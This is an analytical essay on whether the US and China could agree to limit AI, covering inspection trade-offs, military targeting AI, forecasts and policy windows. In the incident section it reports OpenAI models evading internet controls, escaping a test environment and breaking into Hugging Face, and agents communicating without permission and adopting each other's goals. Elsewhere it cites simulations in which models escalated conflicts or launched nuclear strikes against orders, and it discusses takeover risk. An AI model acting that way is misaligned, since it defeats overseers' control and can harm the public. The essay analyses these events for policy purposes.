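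## How does military and intelligence use make limits harder?

Once a government's armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on AI, limiting it means giving up some military strength. Inspectors checking the limit might also learn how that government fights and what it knows. Inspection may be the harder problem, because rivals have agreed to limit weapons they valued highly but have seldom let each other examine their military secrets.

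### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough that secret cheating would probably fail, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building more weapons, than keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both conditions, an agreement that needs inspections will fail.

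In a simplified version of their model, a state has no reason to cheat if:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance, which the state loses once the rival finds out. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than after being punished, and k is the cost of the effort.

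Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, the rival must detect at least 33 per cent of unfinished efforts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the rival must detect at least 88 per cent. If inspections able to detect more than half would expose too many secrets, the two states could reach an agreement in the first case but not in the second.

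AI could make both requirements harder to meet. If AI sped up weapons research, a secret effort would be more likely to succeed before anyone noticed, so inspections would have to be more thorough. If armed forces used the same data centres as civilians, inspectors would see more secrets, so governments would accept less inspection.

Iraq shows how the trade-off can ruin an agreement even when a state has stopped cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA was helping his opponents and had infiltrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to open a data centre, the United States might similarly learn little from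 the refusal about whether China was breaking an agreement.

States also hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would show how low its military stocks were, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". China might likewise oppose inspections that would reveal its shortage of advanced chips.

The theory explains why states may fail to reach an agreement they want, but not why they want one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that both sides must first be open to a deal. The need for secrecy can also be an excuse. By the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals resisted inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

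### What inspectors would see in a data centre

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worst when inspecting what the agreement limits would also expose other secrets. In the 1920s the great powers could limit battleships without inspections, because spies and journalists could see the ships under construction. Observers can learn much less about a data centre from outside, and a commercial one may also do military work.

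The US government has said as much in court. In June 2026 it defended the gas turbines that power a giant data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against an environmental lawsuit. According to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, the Justice Department argued that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports American military operations. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, testified that the military already used xAI's model Grok in its targeting system. Inspectors at such a site might see far more than they came for:

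| What they would check | What it would show about compliance | What else it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The number and layout of chips | Whether the site could carry out a forbidden training run | What to bomb, and how much computing power the armed forces could use |
| A sample of the site's jobs | Whether permitted work accounts for the chips' time | Intelligence reports, target lists or undisclosed software flaws |
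| Unreleased models | Whether a model has a banned ability | How well the country can attack computer networks |

Governments could move military work to separate buildings and open only the commercial ones to inspectors, but the military buildings would then be an obvious place to hide a covert project. Pruet and colleagues also think the line between specialised military AI and general-purpose models is blurring, as general models take over specialised tasks. They say it is an open question whether computing power will become a decisive source of national power. If it does, even the number of chips at a site will be a military secret.

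### Maven in the war on Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. It has since become the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then helps commanders choose targets, the units best placed to strike them and the weapons to use. Since late 2024 it has included Anthropic's model Claude. Commanders could ask for a list of radar stations ranked by importance, for example, and get a new list within minutes of an attack.

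The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many officers shared the work and had probably chosen many of the targets beforehand. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. These figures show how heavily the armed forces used Maven, but not how many targets they would have struck without it.

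The war also showed how hard it is to remove a model from military use. At the end of February, the government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its tools for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, officials had to admit that forces in Iran were still using Claude. The Pentagon turned to xAI, OpenAI and Google instead. Brian Hudson notes in Foreign Policy in Focus that in March the Pentagon also made Maven a formal "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding and extend its use.

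A freeze on frontier training would leave Maven running but stop the armed forces from getting better models, so generals who think AI wins wars would oppose it. The evidence from the war is mixed. By July, the American commander reportedly had few targets left, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

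### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps didn't show that it no longer was. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were responsible, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

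AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports this account. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

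A different account appeared in September. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review described several preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

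Most of these accounts are compatible. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but sped up the decision to attack based on it and left fewer chances to check it. If so, a person may well have approved the strike without a real chance to notice the mistake. A rule that only required human involvement, like the understanding Bessent reported after Shenzhen, might not have prevented the strike.

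The strike does not seem to have made the Pentagon more reluctant to use AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Pentagon has moved towards using more of it. Some targeting experts want automated checks against public maps.

### Government control over new models

The US government increasingly treats the most capable models as strategic assets. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing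 System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

These powers could help an agreement. A government that can have a model withdrawn could also enforce common testing rules on its own companies. But control over release does not limit training, and a government that sees new models before anyone else may come to value that advantage.

Secrecy is also growing. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to find arms control easier, because rivals can learn a lot about them without inspections. As American AI becomes more secret, China would need more intrusive inspections to be equally confident that the United States was complying.

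The weaknesses in internet cryptography show why governments want to learn of such flaws first. Anthropic and OpenAI reported them to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before the public did.

The government's warnings were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies then coordinated to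 calm fears.

If AI models find a weakness in an encryption method, an intelligence agency that learns of it early might use it to read foreign communications. The models' records could also help someone else build an attack, so no government would willingly let a rival sample them, at least until its own systems had switched to safer encryption.

### Could rivals still agree?

The superpowers agreed to limit their nuclear missiles even though those missiles were central to their defence. They did so by finding ways to verify compliance while exposing few other secrets. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when satellites were not yet good enough for the counting that the 1972 agreements relied on.

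Medium-range missiles were harder to count because they moved on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors continuous access to a missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The closest equivalent for AI would be the isolated computer that re-runs sampled jobs. But that computer would have to process the secret material itself, so both governments would need to trust it much more than they trusted the missile sensor. Neutral inspectors who reported only whether a state had complied would face the same problem of trust, as Iraq's experience shows.

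In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) doubt that existing verification methods are good enough. Nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that trained experts could confirm independently. AI researchers have no comparable way to detect a model's harmful behaviour before it happens, and their methods for examining a model's inner workings are too immature to settle a dispute. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, want AI researchers to lead the search for better tools. Their criticism applies much more to rules on how military AI behaves than to limits on training, because inspectors can physically count chips and restrict data cables.

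They also suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control. In the meantime, they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

Governments can also promise to keep humans in charge of certain decisions without opening any systems to inspection. Such promises are hard to verify, but states have their own reasons to keep them. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models played military or political leaders. In a 2024 study, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Today's models may behave differently, and a simulation differs from a real command centre, but the results are a good reason for caution, especially since the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command systems to a wider network that uses AI to interpret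 information.

A binding rule has been much harder to negotiate. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. Those talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a result. The UN secretary-general called for a treaty by the end of 2026, but none is in force. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia among the three against. A year later the United States joined Russia in opposing a follow-up resolution. Even a ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Maven, because human officers are supposed to review every target.

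Shared danger from cyberattacks may be a better basis for cooperation. Banks and ministries in both countries could suffer if criminals learned to break widely used encryption. Safer encryption standards are public, so Washington can urge everyone to adopt them without revealing how the attacks work. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that foreign laboratories are also doing this research, so any advantage from secrecy may be brief. The two governments could therefore warn each other about encryption weaknesses and coordinate deadlines for replacing vulnerable systems.

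This argument gives much less support to limits on the models themselves. The companies say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point is a strong objection to one country slowing down alone. A mutual limit would slow adversaries too, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. Governments would be especially reluctant to let a rival examine models that can break encryption.

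## Does waiting reduce or improve the chance of agreement?

Delay could ruin the chance of an agreement if AI improves faster than diplomats can negotiate, or if one state comes to expect a lead so large that nobody can trust its promises. Delay could also improve the chance, because governments would understand the dangers better, inspectors would have better tools, and an accident might persuade leaders to act. Events in 2026 give some support to both views, since governments became more willing to talk about AI risks while AI research sped up.

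### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors, could mean that a treaty written for one generation of models is out of date before it takes effect.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

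The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own index of test scores. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman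 researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These forecasts are not independent, because METR's report influenced them more than any other source did. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. In August, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's figure is too high.

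If the forecasts are roughly right, negotiators have about a year. The first American and Soviet talks on limiting missiles took two and a half years. If AI progress doubled in speed, talks of that length would span what used to be five years of advances. The two countries agreed to set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A year may therefore be enough for a modest agreement, but probably not for a verified halt, which also needs equipment that nobody has finished building. This is why Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards.

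### Christiano's case for stopping early

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own, with even a president as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

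A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down, and the risk of a takeover in that year at around 10 per cent. He was speaking as a private citizen. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. That history gives his alarm some weight, but his numbers are still personal judgements.

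He thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If a company built something close to superintelligence and then slowed down for safety, a rival could steal the model or the methods and carry on, so pausing then would be much more dangerous for the country that paused than pausing now.

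Christiano admits that few people share his view. His argument is also about what companies should do, so governments could accept it and tighten security without negotiating with anyone. Better security would make a later slowdown safer, but the added secrecy would make it harder for China to check American compliance.

### How good were earlier forecasts?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in recent years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

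| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

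The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described superintelligence arriving during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's measurable predictions and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace described, a figure later revised to 75 per cent. The group's recent forecasts have also shifted a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August, but the dates jumped in November.

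This record is a good reason not to dismiss short timelines, but it can't confirm them. Most of the questions were about test scores and revenue, and high scores do not guarantee that AI can run a research programme. Todd notes that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. Still, a government that planned only for forecasts of slow progress would have been surprised repeatedly since early 2025.

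### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

Even with plenty of time to negotiate, states may fail to agree because they expect the balance of power to change. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use that strength later.

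Suppose a state could force an outcome worth 50 today, perhaps by sabotaging its rival's data centres, but would lose 15 in the process, leaving it with 35. If it waits, the rival will be so much stronger that the state will have to accept an outcome worth 20. The rival would promise it 35 or more to prevent the sabotage. But once the rival is stronger, it can give only 20, and nobody will be able to enforce the promise. The state therefore acts now, although both would have preferred the deal.

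If the state expected to fall only to 40, it would wait, because 40 is better than 35. It acts when it expects to lose more by waiting than by acting. Rapid AI progress makes large losses more likely. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by a METR researcher, points out that when capabilities rise steeply enough, a small initial lead can quickly become overwhelming.

China could be the state in this example if American companies automated AI research first. The roles could also be reversed, since an American official who expected China to overcome its chip shortage might want to use the US lead while it lasted.

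Inspections alone don't solve this problem, because they show only that a rival is keeping its promises today. If the rising state instead handed over chips or access to models worth 15 now, the weaker state could count on 35 in total without trusting any promise. Each side could also remain able to hurt the other, as in Plan A, where the data centres stay exposed to attack.

An agreement to slow AI could itself reduce the commitment problem. If it limited the rival's growth enough that the weaker state expected to keep 40, that state would no longer have a reason to act early. The limits would have to start before the balance of power shifts, so the commitment problem is one of the better theoretical arguments against delay. The argument is much weaker if AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because a gradual shift leaves time for many small bargains.

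### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

States may also find it easier to accept common rules while each thinks it could lose. The worked example of two racing states, with its invented numbers, shows how much this matters. There, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each state, and the value of a race depends on each state's chance of winning:

| Chance of winning | Value of racing if the risk of catastrophe is 10% | Value of racing if the risk is 30% |
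|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 9 |
| 75% | 60 | 24 |
| 90% | 72 | 34 |
| 100% | 80 | 40 |

At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, two evenly matched states would both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a state more than about 75 per cent sure of winning would rather race. At a 30 per cent risk, even a state certain to win does better under mutual restraint. Uncertainty about who would win therefore helps agreement most when governments think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, as Washington seems to.

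A confident leader might still accept unequal terms. If it had a 90 per cent chance of winning a race that carried a 10 per cent risk, a deal that gave it 73 and its rival 47 would leave both better off than racing, which would give the rival an expected 7. But China has long objected to arrangements that would keep it behind.

In late 2026 the winner is still uncertain, though probably less so than before. If American companies doubled their rate of progress while Chinese companies stayed at the old rate, an eight-month American lead would grow within a year to 20 months of progress at the old rate. But Chinese developers could copy methods and use AI in their own research, which would keep the gap smaller. American officials don't talk as if victory were assured. In early September, Bessent said of China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Axios' *Labs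 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him as saying that the United States could not pause because China would not.

His fear shows a limit to the argument. A government that doesn't know who will win may want an agreement as insurance against losing, but it may just as easily race harder. It is more likely to choose an agreement if it believes the other side would keep it.

### What more time could bring

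One argument for waiting is that AI is still poorly understood. Planned Obsolescence calls the scientific understanding of AI capabilities "very nascent" and says the science of making AI pursue the right goals barely qualifies as even that. When METR assessed risks at several AI companies, it had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question, which left little room to discover dangers it had not already thought of. A treaty drafted today would have the same problem.

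A government that waited until now has much more to draw on than it had a year ago. After its models escaped a test environment in July, OpenAI investigated and found that agents had been communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. A negotiator writing rules in 2025 for testing one model at a time could easily have missed this danger. *Pacing the Frontier*, Plan A and METR's review of Anthropic's research also all date from the second half of 2026.

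But new knowledge helps an agreement only if both governments have it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had hardly sped up apart from a single jump. The unreleased models make the acceleration clear. Neither Beijing nor most of Congress can see most of that evidence. Waiting may therefore widen the gap between what American developers know and what the negotiators on both sides know.

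Evidence may also stay ambiguous for longer than governments can safely wait. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. If evaluators with access to private data can say only that this is plausible, a government that waits for clear evidence could act too late.

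More time might also let engineers finish the tools for checking chips, if governments paid them to start, and might bring China closer to equality with the United States. The nuclear superpowers agreed to limit their missiles only after the Soviet Union had caught up. But with AI, two states that are almost level in a decisive race may both cut corners on safety.

### The danger of fixing bad rules early

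An early agreement could commit governments to rules that turn out to be wrong. For instance, a treaty that measured danger only by the size of a training run would have become outdated once developers learned to get better results by using more compute after training. If a treaty between two countries could be changed only with the consent of both, the one that benefited from the outdated rule could block any correction.

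Congress has faced a similar choice over domestic law. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill, released in June 2026, that would require independent audits of frontier developers but stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Critics feared that the ban would keep states from raising their standards as the risks became clearer. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that the bill would start building the federal expertise that any later law would need, and that holding out for a better bill would waste time. If AI progressed at twice its old pace, those three years would bring six years' worth of change, which strengthens both arguments.

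Negotiators can reduce the danger of a badly designed agreement with short terms and regular reviews. A two-year agreement under which countries notify each other of large training runs would do little harm if it proved badly designed, and it would give officials practice in working together. Planned Obsolescence supports Plan A's proposal for open research because outside scientists could then spot dangerous practices that negotiators had not described in advance. The newsletter accepts that this would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead.

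A government that expects to be stronger in two years may refuse to renew an agreement that has an expiry date. Even so, the fear of bad rules is a good reason to begin with modest, temporary measures and a weak reason to do nothing.

### Crises and policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon examined how issues reach the top of the US government's agenda. He described three streams that usually run separately: problems that attract attention, policies that experts have prepared, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the three come together. It usually closes quickly, so officials tend to adopt an idea that somebody has already worked out.

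Kingdon wrote about domestic policy, and a treaty needs such an opening in at least two countries at once. The 1963 hotline had one, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the US and Soviet governments and the technology was simple. A similar shock might do more for an AI agreement than years of quiet diplomacy. In the scenario that accompanies Plan A, mounting public alarm leads governments to make a crude deal in a hurry and improve it later.

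Depending on a crisis is risky because the first serious accident might be too large to recover from. A smaller one might turn the two countries against each other, especially if each blamed the other's companies. Someone also has to notice what has happened. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw some of its agents' forbidden behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. The company disclosed its role in the resulting break-in only on 21 July.

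### Did the summer's incidents lead to the September dialogue?

The July incident is the clearest test so far of whether a warning can prompt governments to act. During internal security tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Two months later, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

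| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence that the July incident caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find long-hidden security flaws | None, since it came earlier |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause AI | None, since it came earlier |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face break-in | |
| Late July | OpenAI delays some frontier training | Direct: the company says so |
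| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Partial: some alarm, but many other causes |
| 4 August | Congressman Josh Gottheimer supports the statement | Direct: he cites the incidents |
| 20–25 September | The two governments discuss and accept an incident channel | Indirect: the subject and timing fit |

The evidence is best for OpenAI's own response, which the company says included delaying training runs after the incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Congressman Gottheimer said he supported the petition because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*,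 2026). But he is one member of the House of Representatives, and his support did not change any law.

The employees' statement is harder to explain. It appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the incident seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. But the statement is mainly about automated AI research, and Anthropic had made a similar request seven weeks earlier. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and staff at four rival companies probably needed more than a week to agree on it. The AI researcher David Krueger described the mood to Nolan as a general unease "that a lot of things contribute to". The incident may well have persuaded more people to sign without being the reason for the statement.

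The public record shows that the September dialogue followed the summer's incidents, but little about whether they caused it. Bessent's proposal for incident alerts was an obvious response to them. But Trump had discussed AI with Xi in May, state visits take months to arrange, and company leaders had issued several new warnings in early September. The governments' short statements on AI do not explain what prompted them. Draft proposals from before and after 21 July, or testimony from the negotiators, would be much better evidence.

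The result does fit Kingdon's account. An incident channel was a familiar idea that needed no inspectors and cost little, so governments could adopt it as soon as they were interested. Nobody had an equally ready system for limiting training. Bessent had ruled out a pause less than two weeks before he proposed the alerts. That summer's alarm was enough to get an agreement on warnings, but it did not change Washington's view of limits.

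The same months also support the argument that delay reduces the chance of agreement. When Anthropic called for a pause option in June, it said that AI able to improve itself had not yet arrived and was not inevitable. By November, METR had found that the company's pace of progress had doubled, and the two governments had not opened talks on slowing it down.

### Would the public support limits?

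Voters could make an agreement easier to reach, at least in the United States. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Transformer reported in June 2026 that 26 per cent of Americans supported building AI data centres, the lowest share among 15 large economies.

Neither result shows that Americans want a treaty with China. People may oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or noise, and they can easily favour safety rules in a survey that doesn't mention falling share prices or a Chinese lead. Pollsters would get better evidence by asking people about a specific agreement, including inspections of American sites, and then asking them again after they had heard the main objections.

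Chinese public opinion is harder to measure, because people may be reluctant to criticise a national priority in a survey, and it affects policy differently, because they can't vote out the leadership. A poll that found strong Chinese support for AI would therefore be weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept limits. The party's publications, such as the Qiushi essay on losing control of AI, are probably a better guide to what its leaders are willing to consider.

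Delay could move American opinion in either direction. More incidents or job losses would probably increase support for limits, while useful products and rising pension balances would reduce it. Public concern helps negotiators most when they can point to a particular proposal. In 2026 American voters could tell pollsters they were worried about AI, but neither government had proposed an agreement for them to support.
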